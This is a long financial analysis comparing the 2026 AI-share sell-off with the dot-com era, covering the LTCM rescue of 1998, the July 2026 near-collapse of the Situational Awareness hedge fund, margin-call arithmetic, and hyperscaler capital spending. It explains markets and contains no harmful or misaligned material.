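刘 and 郝 largely accepted this. They called any simple, static analogy mechanical or even useless, and said the history was valuable for showing why shares fell each time and why they recovered. They thought a lasting recovery in 2026 would need some relief from interest-rate pressure and, above all, a new advance in the industry. As a recent example, they said investors had also worried about excessive AI spending in the last quarter of 2025, and stopped only when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, produced strong results early in 2026.

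In *是泡沫破灭，还是牛市中继* ("A burst bubble, or a pause in a bull market?"), a 1 September analysis from a Chinese research institute, 伍, 胡 and 李 (2026) distinguished a value bubble, in which a technology cannot produce lasting cash for the companies that sell it, from a trading bubble, in which the business works but investors have paid too much too early. They placed the internet shares of 2000 in the first group and AI in the second. They therefore judged July to be a pause, but warned that it might be long and wearing. The distinction is helpful, but it moves the argument from the pattern of prices to the state of the business, about which analysts disagreed just as much.

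### Lining up ChatGPT with Netscape

Other analysts did try to say which date in the 1990s boom matched the present. Bespoke, an American research firm, has published a chart comparing the Nasdaq's gain since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with its gain after the December 1994 release of Netscape's browser, which introduced many people to the web. At day 703, the index was up 105.6% in the AI era and 132.5% in the earlier one, according to the website AIgazine.

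CJ Brott of the investment firm Capital Ideas described a later version in *CJ's Weekly Market Memo* (2026), dated 25 July. After 891 trading days the gains were 138% and 159%, which put the market at "the equivalent of August 1998". Brott concluded that violent corrections are a normal part of technology booms, since the 1990s boom ran for another year and a half after the LTCM crisis.

The day count was a month old. By the exchange calendar, day 891 was 22 June 2026, when the SOX set its record, so the 138% gain was measured before the July fall. Two other figures are consistent with that date. The website AI Bubble Tracker's *AI Bubble vs Dot-Com Bubble* had a similar chart at day 858 in early May, and the memo's count of 139 trading days in 2026 brings the total to about 913 by 23 July.

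The next table shows the match for both dates, recalculated in trading days and in calendar time. It also shows the results when the count starts instead on the day Netscape went public in August 1995.

| Start of the internet boom | Method of counting | Match for 22 June 2026 | Match for 24 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser released, 15 December 1994 | Trading days | Late June 1998 | End of July 1998 |
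| Browser released, 15 December 1994 | Calendar time | Early July 1998 | Early August 1998 |
| Shares listed, 9 August 1995 | Trading days | Mid-February 1999 | Late March 1999 |
| Shares listed, 9 August 1995 | Calendar time | Start of March 1999 | Start of April 1999 |

Brott's August 1998 is about right for the date of the memo. The method of counting shifts it by less than two weeks, but the choice of starting point shifts it by almost eight months. There is a case for either starting point. The browser's release is more like ChatGPT's, since both put a new technology in front of the public. The share listing better marks when investors became excited, and the chart is about share prices.

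The two starting points imply different futures. In August 1998 the boom had 19 months left, and a financial crisis was about to begin. By the spring of 1999 the crisis was over, and the boom had less than a year left. Dating the start of the AI boom some months after ChatGPT appeared could also match July 2026 to an earlier point in the 1990s.

Even the August 1998 match, if taken literally in late July 2026, implied that the worst of the fall was still to come. The Nasdaq lost 20% in August 1998 alone, and at its October low it was 28% below its August opening level, according to StatMuse. CJ Brott mentioned the 1998 crisis but expected the 2026 correction to end over the summer. Chip shares did fall further, and Kadoa's *The AI sell-off compared to well-known stock market crashes* (2026) put the SOX 36% below its June record on 6 November.

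The similar gains add little support for the idea that the AI boom will follow the course of the 1990s boom. The Nasdaq rose by roughly 28% a year in one period and 31% in the other, but a market can rise at that pace for three and a half years and then take a different course. If the AI boom did follow the overlay, it would peak in early 2028. On AI Bubble Tracker's figures, the Nasdaq would by then have gained 582% since ChatGPT's release and would stand at almost three times its June 2026 level.

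One forecast that used 1998 correctly predicted the timing of the fall, though a single success is not much of a record. In December 2025 the Chinese broker Guosen Securities placed AI at about early 1998, based on revenue growth, profit margins and the premium investors were paying for growth, as Wallstreetcn's *Is AI now at "1998" compared to the internet bubble?* (2025) reported. Guosen expected a moderate correction in mid-2026 and then a faster, more bubble-like rise. The correction came on time but was more severe than forecast, giving the SOX its worst month since 2008.

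### The chip index and February 2000

Prof G Media made another price comparison at the end of June. It noted that the semiconductor index had gained more than 230% in 14 months, which it had done only once before, between December 1998 and February 2000. By this comparison, July 2026 corresponds to a much later date, March 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst.

The newsletter gave no source for the figure, though the index's near-doubling between April and June makes it plausible. Both periods start soon after a deep fall, so part of each gain was recovery. The 14 months to June 2026 go back to April 2025, when chip shares hit the bottom of a 40% drop, by Kadoa's measure, and the earlier period starts two months after the low of October 1998. If an index drops from 100 to 60 and then rises by 230%, it reaches 198, which is still a remarkable rise but only about double its old high.

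The comparison also rests on one precedent, in an index whose records go back only to 1994. Prof G Media did not treat the comparison as decisive. It thought a correction would resemble the 2022 bear market more than the 2000 crash, because the big technology companies had the cash to pay for their data centres.

The two comparisons point to dates 18 months apart, August 1998 and February 2000, and investors would make opposite decisions depending on which they accepted. The arithmetic on share prices is correct in both, but the Bespoke chart measures time since a product appeared and uses a broad index, while the 14-month comparison measures how fast prices moved and uses only chipmakers. Chip shares may have been further along in the boom than the rest of the market, which would fit a month in which they collapsed and most other American shares did not.

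On 27 July, 虎嗅网's *科网泡沫，最后120天* (2026) ("The internet bubble's last 120 days") likened the situation to a mid-course correction in 1998 or at the start of 2000, provided that new uses of AI took off. The boom had much longer left to run in 1998 than in 2000. After the dip of January 2000, the Nasdaq rose by about 30% in two months before the boom ended.

### LPL's reasons for doubting the parallel

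LPL Financial, an American brokerage, drew its own version of the overlay in May. *Using the Late 90s as a Comp*, by its chief equity strategist, Buchbinder, compares the Nasdaq 100's gains after the same two product releases. The index had risen more than 140% since ChatGPT's release, whereas it rose more than 1,090% between Netscape's release and the March 2000 peak. Buchbinder concluded that the market might be "more like 1997" than late 1999 or early 2000.

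Matching the two eras on the same chart by time elapsed gives a later date. The data ended on 11 May 2026, and the same length of time after Netscape's release leads to late May 1998. The earlier year presumably comes from matching the size of the gain, which had been more gradual in the AI era.

Buchbinder did not think it was a great comparison and listed several differences. The companies leading the AI boom were funding most of it from their own cash flow. Technology shares traded at 25 times forecast earnings, compared with 58 times in March 2000. Companies going public had proven businesses and sizeable revenue. AI was also early in its cycle, with data centre construction well under way but widespread adoption barely begun.

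The first three of these concern fundamentals and favour the bulls. But they also weaken the overlay, because if AI companies differ so much from those of the 1990s in their finances and valuations, the Nasdaq's path after 1997 is a poor guide to how long the AI boom will last. The optimistic case then depends on cash flow, valuations and demand, which could deteriorate at any time.

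## LTCM and the collapse of the fund Situational Awareness

On 30 July 2026, five days after CJ Brott wrote in a memo that the market was at the equivalent of August 1998, the hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly failed. Hedge funds are private investment pools for wealthy people and institutions, and few rules limit how much they can borrow. Situational Awareness had bet on AI shares with borrowed money, and it sold most of its listed shares to a rival because its lenders wanted more cash. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that nearly failed in 1998, lost $1.8 billion in August of that year and began to run short of cash for its lenders.

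The collapse of Situational Awareness seemed to strengthen the case for comparing 2026 with 1998. The 1990s boom outlived the LTCM crisis, so the collapse of one overextended fund did not necessarily mean the end of the AI boom. This argument depends on how similar the two collapses were and how much the Federal Reserve contributed to the 1998 recovery by cutting interest rates three times that autumn.

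### How LTCM lost its money

LTCM, founded in 1994, looked for similar investments whose prices had drifted apart. For example, McDonough (1998), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress that LTCM would buy corporate bonds and short government bonds when the gap between their yields, called the spread, was unusually wide. Shorting the government bonds meant borrowing and selling them, then buying them back later. LTCM made money if the spread narrowed and lost money if it widened.

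Such trades earn very little on each dollar. A change of 0.1 percentage points in the yield of a bond with ten years to run moves its price by only about 0.7%. LTCM made these small gains worthwhile by borrowing. Leverage is the ratio of an investor's total holdings to their own money. With leverage of 25, a 0.7% gain on the holdings adds about 18% to the investor's own money, and a 0.7% loss takes away the same amount.

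LTCM returned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996 and a little under 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997 it handed $2.7 billion back to its investors, which left it with $4.8 billion of capital, but it did not reduce its positions. By August 1998 it held more than $125 billion of assets. Its leverage was above 25 to 1 even when measured against the $4.8 billion it had in January, according to the official inquiry, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999).

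LTCM's leverage was not unusual on Wall Street. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, put it at 28, compared with 34 at Goldman Sachs and 30 at Merrill Lynch. But those two firms owned less volatile assets and had other sources of income. Most hedge funds that borrowed had leverage below 2.

On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought the safest government bonds, and spreads widened almost everywhere at once. 刘 and 郝 report that the extra yield on risky American company bonds rose from 4.0 percentage points in mid-August to 6.8 in mid-October. LTCM had spread its trades over many countries and expected gains in one place to offset losses in another. But most of its trades were bets that spreads would narrow, so they lost money together.

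LTCM's own money fell from $4.1 billion at the end of July to $2.3 billion at the end of August. On 2 September the partners told their investors that the fund had lost 52% since the start of the year. It held $125 billion of assets, so its leverage had reached about 54. Losses alone had doubled it. LTCM tried to sell, but its positions were so large and buyers so scarce that it could not get out quickly without losing more. Meanwhile, its lenders demanded as much collateral as they could get.

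### The rescue and the rate cuts

Officials from the New York Fed visited LTCM on Sunday 20 September. If the fund defaulted, more than 75 banks and other firms would try to close their trades with it at the same time. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners might lose a total of $3 billion to $5 billion. McDonough told Congress that losses of this size would not have been reason enough for the Fed to intervene. He was more worried that some credit markets would stop working for a day or longer, which would make borrowing more expensive for ordinary businesses.

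Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan met at the New York Fed on 22 September, and the Swiss bank UBS joined them. They concluded that they could not remove the positions from the fund, so they drew up a plan for its lenders to invest in it together. On the morning of 23 September, another group of investors offered to buy the portfolio, but the offer expired at 12:30 p.m. Later that day, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to invest about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The existing owners kept 10%, worth about $400 million at that price.

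The Fed hosted the meetings and encouraged the rescue, but provided no public money. Greenspan still had to defend its role before Congress, where he argued that LTCM's failure could have damaged several economies, including America's, according to CNNfn's *Fed chief defends bailout* (1998).

Six days after the rescue, on 29 September, the Federal Reserve (1998) cut its main interest rate from about 5.5% to 5.25%, citing weakness abroad and tighter financial conditions at home. It cut the rate again on 15 October, citing growing caution among lenders. A third cut, on 17 November, brought the rate to 4.75%. By then markets had calmed considerably, though the Federal Reserve still saw "unusual strains".

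### Aschenbrenner's fund

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that AI would advance very fast and need an enormous build-out of chips, data centres and power stations. A month later he started a hedge fund of the same name, though he had never managed money before. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that his first backers put in $225 million and that the fund gained more than 1,000% in two years.

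The fund bought shares in companies that supply the AI build-out and sold short software companies that Aschenbrenner expected AI to damage. At the end of June, its two biggest American shareholdings were in the memory makers Sandisk ($5.7 billion) and Micron ($5.6 billion). 赵's *“AI股神”崩盘记* ("The fall of the 'god of AI stocks'"), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction, reports that the two made up more than 56% of the shares in the fund's regulatory filing. The filing left out short positions, most private investments and foreign shares such as SK Hynix.

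According to 赵, the fund borrowed about $3 for every $1 of its own, and sometimes more. Goldman Sachs lent to it from the start and promoted it at a conference for new fund managers. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citigroup also became lenders.

Reports disagree on the fund's size. Son and 赵 put it at about $45 billion in early July, while *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) called it a $24 billion fund. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the reported 3-to-1 borrowing. If the fund had $45 billion of its own money and borrowed three times that, it would have held $180 billion of investments, but the American shares in its filing came to about $20 billion. Either the $45 billion included borrowed money or the 3-to-1 ratio applied to only part of the portfolio. The percentage losses are more reliable than the dollar amounts.

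### The arithmetic of a margin call

A bank that lends against shares wants them to be worth comfortably more than the loan. When the shares fall, it makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. A borrower who cannot meet the call has to sell shares. The table starts with an investor who holds shares worth 4, bought with 1 of their own money and 3 of borrowed money.

| Fall in share prices | Value of holdings | Debt | Own money left | Leverage | Holdings to sell to bring leverage back to 4 |
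|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4 | None |
| 5% | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 4.75 | 16% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 6 | 33% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 16 | 75% |
| 25% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | No limit | All |

After a 20% fall the investor has 0.2 of own money behind 3.2 of holdings. Leverage of 4 now allows holdings of only 0.8, so the investor must sell 2.4, or three-quarters of the total, and repay that much debt. If L is the starting leverage and f is the fall in prices, the share of the holdings to sell is:

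(L − 1) × f ÷ (1 − f)

After the same fall, an investor with leverage of 2 would need to sell only a quarter of their holdings, and one who had not borrowed would not need to sell any.

It would not help much if the bank let leverage rise to 5, because the investor would still have to sell 69% of the holdings. The investor could keep all the shares by paying off debt with new cash equal to 60% of the original stake, but would have to find that cash just after losing most of the stake.

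The calculation also assumes that the investor can sell at the market price. If a buyer insists on a 10% discount, shares worth 2.4 bring in only 2.16. The 0.24 loss is more than the 0.2 the investor had left, so selling to satisfy the bank wipes the investor out.

By this arithmetic, a fund that held the SOX with leverage of 4 from the index's June record would have lost everything well before 29 July, when the index was down about 29%. Situational Awareness lost about two-thirds of its value in July. It survived partly because about a third of its holdings were stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic. Banks do not normally lend against such shares, because they have no daily price and are hard to sell, so no bank could force the fund to give them up.

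### The sale to Citadel

On 24 July Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors that the fund had gained 439% after fees in the first half of the year, and that it seemed a good time to put in more money. The emergency sale came six days later (Brown, 2026, *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*).

Other traders had probably guessed what was happening. Banks that serve hedge funds send their clients daily summaries of hedge funds' trades, and in July these showed steadily falling leverage in technology. According to 赵, short sellers concluded that a large fund was in trouble and bet against the shares Aschenbrenner was known to own. Sandisk, Nebius, Bloom Energy and Core Scientific fell 9% to 24% from 24 to 28 July. John Pfeffer, an early investor in the fund, said it felt as if Aschenbrenner was being hunted. Pfeffer had money at stake, and memory shares were falling around the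 world that week, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from traders targeting the fund.

As investors moved money out of chipmakers, the fund was losing money on what it had bought. It was also losing money on its short positions, because shares in Adobe and other software companies rose.

The fund first tried to raise cash from its Anthropic stake, worth about $5 billion. Anthropic has to approve any transfer of its shares, which limited the search for buyers to investors that already owned some. On 29 July the fund offered them a 10% discount and gave them 12 hours. One firm, Greenoaks, worked through the night and expected to complete the purchase at eight the next morning.

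At the same time, Aschenbrenner was negotiating with Citadel, the hedge fund firm run by Ken Griffin. Early on 30 July Citadel agreed to buy shares from the fund at about 10% below the market price, and they signed at around 9:10, 20 minutes before the New York market opened. The would-be buyers of the Anthropic stake learned that morning that the fund no longer needed them, and some were furious. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that Citadel took only the part of the share portfolio that the fund had financed with borrowed money. Brown reported that the stake had once been estimated at $16 billion.

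Shares that the fund had owned rose when the news came out on Thursday 30 July. Relief that a desperate seller had gone may explain part of the rise, but Microsoft had published strong results the evening before, and there is no good way to separate the two effects. The fund was too small to have caused the whole July slump, since $16 billion is less than 1% of the value the SOX's members lost that month. But its selling could do much more harm to the few companies in which it had large holdings.

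### The fund after July

Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, citing a letter to investors seen by the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. On these figures, an investor with $100 in the fund on 1 January had $539 by the end of June. The July loss of 67% cut this to about $178, and it recovered to $188.50 by the end of September. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June had only $35 by then.

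These results do not include the further fall in AI shares in October. By then the fund had far less debt to magnify a loss, but it was still heavily invested in AI. After Anthropic went public, about 70% of the portfolio was in public companies.

In July Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund no longer used bank loans to enlarge its bets. By November he was talking to banks about borrowing again and to investors about a relaunch, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The fund was looking for a chief risk officer and had about 30 employees, compared with eight in a June filing.

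### Margin debt in South Korea

Forced selling by one borrower can spread to others. If one fund's sales push prices down another 5%, every other investor with leverage of 4 has to sell 16% of their holdings to return to that leverage, and those sales lower prices again. The selling ends when the borrowers have repaid enough, or when somebody with cash decides the shares are cheap.

In South Korea, ordinary savers had also borrowed to buy shares. Margin loans, which brokers make against their customers' shares, reached a record 38 trillion won ($26.4 billion) in June, and much of the money went into Samsung and SK Hynix. By mid-July the KOSPI had fallen 27% from its high. The strategist Tom Lee estimated that 1.2 million accounts, as many as one in ten, had received margin calls (Ma, 2026, *A massive margin call and ‘push-button liquidity’ have torched stocks*). After a 27% fall, a saver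 who had borrowed as much as they put in would have needed to sell 37% of their shares to return to their original leverage of 2.

Leveraged funds added to the selling pressure. A fund that promises twice the daily move of a share has to reset its leverage to 2 every day, whatever its managers think of the price. If the share falls by 11%, as the KOSPI nearly did on 28 July, the fund must sell about 12% of its holdings.

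Brown described Aschenbrenner's fund and a Seoul household with borrowed money in two chip shares as "the same position in different wrappers". The fund owned SK Hynix, so it lost money when Koreans had to sell the shares. Brown noted that many Korean accounts met their margin calls in the same week as Aschenbrenner, but Ma's report shows that a great many had already done so by 18 July. The first wave of selling therefore hurt the fund before the fund added to the second.

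Lee thought the fall was healthy because it cleared out speculation without hurting most of the American market, and he expected AI shares to recover later in the year. Forced selling of this kind does create bargains if the businesses are sound. But it also shows that borrowed money had helped to raise prices, so the earlier prices are a poor guide to what the shares are worth.

### How alike the two collapses were

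| | LTCM, 1998 | Situational Awareness, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main bet | Narrowing gaps between bond yields | Rising shares in AI suppliers, especially memory makers |
| Leverage | More than 25 | About 4, at least on part of the portfolio |
| Loss to investors | Almost 90% from January to September | 67% in July |
| Way out | 14 firms invested $3.6 billion | One rival bought the indebted share portfolio |
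| Lenders | Became the owners of the fund | Got their money back |
| Central bank | Hosted the talks, then cut rates | No reported part in the sale |

LTCM had higher leverage, but that alone does not make it the riskier fund. It tried to protect itself against a general fall in markets by pairing one bond with another, and its partners claimed that the whole portfolio was no riskier than owning the S&P 500 without borrowing. They were badly wrong, but Aschenbrenner bet much more directly on volatile shares. The SOX often moved 4% in a day in July, and an investor with leverage of 4 loses 16% of their own money when it falls that much.

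The two funds made a similar mistake about diversification. LTCM's bond trades in different countries all lost money at the same time, and so did Aschenbrenner's purchases of chip shares and his bets against software. GAO found that LTCM's lenders relied too much on the reputations of its partners and competed for its business, and Brown similarly criticized the banks that let Aschenbrenner borrow so much against so few companies.

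LTCM's troubles threatened more institutions than those of Situational Awareness did. LTCM had about 75 trading partners in short-term loans backed by bonds and about 50 in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other prices. If it had failed, these firms would all have had to replace their lost contracts at once, in markets with few buyers. Situational Awareness owed money to a handful of large banks, and much of the collateral was listed shares that they could sell on any trading day. A single buyer bought its most heavily indebted holdings in less than a day, and Brown saw no contagion. He thought the banks had learned from the 2021 failure of Archegos, an investment firm whose collapse caused large losses at several of its lenders.

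In 1998 the lenders had to put in billions of dollars to avoid a bigger loss, whereas in 2026 the fund repaid its banks with the proceeds of the sale and its investors bore the loss. 赵 repeated a report that one of those investors, the trading firm Jane Street, had lost about $15 billion in July, mostly through the fund. That would be half of even the highest estimate of the fund's July loss, so the figure needs better evidence. Stenlund (2026) reported in *Hedgefondjätten köpte rivalens aktier till reapris* that Citadel's funds gained nearly 6% in July. *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), published when the trade magazine Risk gave Citadel that award, reported that Citadel made a profit when it later sold the positions it had bought from the fund.

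July 2026 threatened the financial system much less than September 1998 did. This helps the bulls in one way, since a boom that survived LTCM could surely survive the loss of one AI fund. But it also makes the comparison less useful to them. The 1998 crisis frightened the whole market, and share prices recovered when the fear passed. In 2026 investors were worried about memory supply and AI spending, and Citadel's purchase resolved neither concern. The SOX fell further in the autumn, after the fund's emergency was over.

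### What the collapse meant for the AI boom

Aaron Brown, a former head of research at the investment firm AQR, argued that the 439% gain should itself have alarmed people. He used a formula that John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 for how much to bet when the odds are in your favour. In its usual form for investments, the long-run growth rate g depends on leverage L, the yearly return above cash m and the yearly volatility s, a measure of how widely returns swing:

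g = L × m − (L² × s²) ÷ 2

Expected return rises in proportion to leverage, but the damage from large swings rises with the square of leverage. Brown generously assumed a return (m) of 40% a year above cash and volatility (s) of 50%. The best leverage is then m ÷ s², or 1.6, and the fund would grow at a rate of 17% per half-year. At twice that leverage, 3.2, the growth rate is zero. At 4 it is −0.4, so in a typical year the investor would lose a third of their money compared with holding cash, even though the shares themselves were an excellent investment.

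Brown calculated that a fund using the best leverage would gain 439% in six months less than once in a century, so Aschenbrenner must have been lucky as well as bold. A gain that large is a sign of either heavy borrowing or extreme concentration, and the fund turned out to have both. Concentration alone could have produced it, since Sandisk rose 858% over the same six months and an investor who held only Sandisk would have beaten the fund without borrowing.

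Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, focused more on why investors take such risks. *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026) summarises his argument that strong conviction, which fund managers treat as a virtue, leads them to concentrate their holdings and borrow until one bad month can ruin them. On this reading, the fund's mistake was the size of its bet on AI rather than the choice to bet on AI.

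The fate of the Anthropic stake supports Damodaran's argument. The stake was as much a bet on AI as the chip shares were, and the fund kept it because nobody had lent against it. In November Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in its share listing, compared with nearly $1 trillion during the crisis. Aschenbrenner could be right about AI and still lose two-thirds of his investors' money in a month. His fund's collapse is therefore weak evidence that AI shares were in a bubble, and bears who treated it as proof mistook a problem with the fund's borrowing for a sign that the shares were overpriced.

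### Interest rates in 1998 and 2026

The largest difference is that the Fed cut rates by 0.75 percentage points in seven weeks in 1998, whereas in late July 2026 investors expected it to raise them. 刘 and 郝 reported on 27 July that futures prices, which reflect investors' bets on the Fed's decisions, implied increases in September and December.

Inflation was the reason for the difference. In its 1998 statements, the Fed described inflation as low or contained, so cutting rates carried little risk. In 2026, a rate cut to help investors would have risked adding to the inflation that higher oil prices were causing.

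The Nasdaq's fall in 1998 came from a lower P/E rather than lower earnings, so most of the early recovery had to come from investors paying more for each dollar of profit. Lower interest rates encourage them to do that. If rates were rising instead, AI shares would need faster profit growth to make the same recovery.

The Nasdaq kept falling after both the rescue and the first cut, and reached its closing low on 8 October, a week before the second cut. It then more than tripled by March 2000, and interest-rate cuts totalling 0.75 percentage points can account for only a small part of that rise.

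The Fed also did not cut rates in 1998 to support technology shares. McDonough told Congress that he was alarmed by the sudden rise in borrowing costs for companies and poorer countries, and that the fall in share prices had not been exceptional. No rise on that scale had happened by the end of July 2026, although Ma reported that investors were placing fewer orders for hyperscalers' bonds. The Fed would therefore be most likely to repeat its rate cuts if the trouble in AI shares spread to the credit markets. This complicates the bulls' comparison with 1998, because trouble in those markets would also threaten the borrowing that was starting to pay for data centres.

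## The 2000 crash and the money behind AI spending

Internet and telecom companies had also bought much of their equipment in the late 1990s with money from investors and lenders. When that funding stopped in 2000 and 2001, the equipment makers lost their customers, and technology shares did not recover as they had after the LTCM crisis. Bears thought AI shares could fall in the same way because chipmakers depended on a few large customers that had begun to borrow heavily. Bulls replied that these customers were among the most profitable companies in the world and could pay for most of their data centres themselves.

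### From the March 2000 peak to the October 2002 low

The Nasdaq Composite peaked on 10 March 2000 and the S&P 500 two weeks later. By 9 October 2002, the Nasdaq Composite had fallen 78% and the S&P 500 had fallen 49%. Wittenstein, Vlastelica and Reinicke, in *Stumbling US stock market raises spectre of dot-com era reckoning*, put the total loss at about $5 trillion. The S&P 500 did not return to its record level until 2007. The Nasdaq 100, which had lost more than 80%, took over 15 years to recover.

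The fall lasted 31 months and included two strong rallies:

| Date | Nasdaq Composite at the close | Below the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2000 | 5,048.62 | – |
| 23 May 2000 | 3,164.55 | 37% |
| 1 September 2000 | 4,234.33 | 16% |
| 29 December 2000 | 2,470.52 | 51% |
| 21 September 2001 | 1,423.19 | 72% |
| 4 January 2002 | 2,059.38 | 59% |
| 9 October 2002 | 1,114.11 | 78% |

In the summer of 2000 the index rose by 34%, and an investor could easily have concluded that the boom had survived another large fall. The rally that began in September 2001 was larger, at 45%, but it ended well below the level of a year earlier.

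No single piece of news set off the crash. Wittenstein and colleagues point to rising interest rates, a recession in Japan and a sudden distrust of companies without profits. The Fed had raised its main rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000. During 2001 it cut the rate to 1.75%, a far larger cut than the 0.75 percentage points of 1998, but the Nasdaq still lost another fifth of its value that year. Cheaper credit had helped in 1998, when technology companies still had plenty of customers. By 2001 many of those customers had run out of money or had more equipment than they could use.

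### Why prices kept falling

By March 2000, at least 13 companies in the Nasdaq 100 had spent more cash than they took in over the previous year. Smaller companies were weaker. Pets.com, an online pet shop, raised $50 million from Amazon and other investors in June 1999, sold shares to the public in February 2000 and was out of business by November. Companies like this could keep buying servers and advertising only while investors kept funding them.

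Xu Liang, who wrote the essay of 7 August 2026 that likened the July fall to a blend of 1996, 1997 and 1998, describes what happened next as a loop:

1. Share prices fall.
2. Companies that rely on outside money can no longer raise it.
3. They cut their spending on servers, networks and data centres.
4. Their suppliers' orders and profits fall.
5. Suppliers end up with unsold goods, idle factories and debts they struggle to pay, so share prices fall again.

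When orders fall, suppliers' profits fall faster, because many of their costs stay the same. Suppose a supplier sells $100 million of equipment, with $50 million of fixed costs and $30 million of costs that vary with sales. Its profit is $20 million. If orders drop by 30%, revenue falls to $70 million and variable costs fall to $21 million, so the supplier loses $1 million.

The danger is hard to see in advance because a sale looks the same in the supplier's accounts whether the customer pays out of profits or with money recently raised from shareholders. In the four earlier falls that the CICC analysts studied, share prices dropped but earnings held up, so the shares became cheaper relative to earnings. After March 2000, earnings fell after prices did, so shares that looked cheap often were not.

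### Telecom networks and Cisco

The largest buyers of network equipment were telecom companies, which borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, found that it was roughly doubling every year. Over two years, traffic would grow about 157-fold at the first rate and fourfold at the second. Much of the new cable went unused and was known as "dark fibre".

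Traffic kept growing after the crash, but equipment makers' sales still fell because they depended on how fast traffic grew. If traffic doubles from 100 units to 200, operators need equipment for another 100. If it then grows by 25%, to 250, they need equipment for only 50 more, so equipment sales halve even though traffic is at a record high.

Cisco's revenue in the quarter to October 2000 was $6.5 billion, about two-thirds more than a year earlier, although the Nasdaq had already fallen about 35% in the crash. Cisco expected the growth to continue, and between July 2000 and January 2001 its inventory of parts and unsold goods rose from $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

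Cisco's revenue then fell by 30% in one quarter, from $6.75 billion in the three months to January 2001 to $4.73 billion in the three months to April. The company wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory, lost $2.7 billion in the quarter and announced about 8,500 job cuts. Its shares lost almost 90% of their value between March 2000 and October 2002.

Cisco survived, but some companies that bought network equipment filed for bankruptcy, including Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, in January 2002 and the telecom company WorldCom that July. Equipment makers, including Cisco and its rival Lucent, had also lent customers money to buy more equipment. This raised sales during the boom, but when those customers failed, the lenders lost the sales and the loans.

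### The hyperscalers' cash flow

Xu thought the source of the money was the main difference between 2000 and 2026. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have large, profitable businesses and can wait longer for a return, so they would not stop spending entirely if investors refused to lend to them.

They continued to spend more after the July fall. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up what the four companies planned to spend in 2026, in billions of dollars:

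| | January plan | July plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | about 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

In late July, Amazon and Microsoft confirmed spending plans totaling $395 billion. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October, but only because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. The four companies' capital spending reached $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion in 2027.

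The weak point in the bulls' case is free cash flow, the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $151 billion in the year to June 2026, and then to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Another quarterly fall of $88 billion, like the latest one, would take it below zero.

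Free cash flow also differs widely among the companies in the total. Amazon's yearly free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期* (罗, 2026) reported that Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, its second negative quarter in a row, but that Microsoft still generated $18.6 billion. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described a widening divide between Microsoft and rivals that had to rely more on investors.

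A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the same quarter, and its cloud revenue more than doubled. Its accounts spread the cost of equipment over the years it will be in use. But the equipment has to pay for itself within that time. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and network equipment, which generally last six years. A company that buys $60 billion of such equipment needs to earn $10 billion a year from it to recover the purchase price, before electricity, staff and interest.

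Because of this short life, a surplus of AI chips would clear faster than the surplus of fibre did. Owners would eventually have to replace their chips, so chipmakers would get some of their orders back. But the short life is bad for the hyperscalers, which can't wait a decade for demand to catch up, as an owner of dark fibre could.

Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* gives the scale of what lenders were counting on in September. Analysts expected the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, before capital spending, to triple from $600 billion to $2 trillion. If it stayed at $600 billion while spending rose to $1 trillion, the companies would need to find about $400 billion a year elsewhere. (The two figures may cover slightly different groups of companies, so the gap is approximate.)

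The hyperscalers could close that gap by spending less. A cut from $1 trillion to $600 billion would leave them financially healthy, but their suppliers would lose 40% of those orders, a bigger drop than Cisco's 30%. Strong cash flow makes hyperscalers unlikely to go bankrupt like WorldCom, but this protects their lenders much more than chipmakers' shareholders, because hyperscalers can stop buying chips even when they can afford them.

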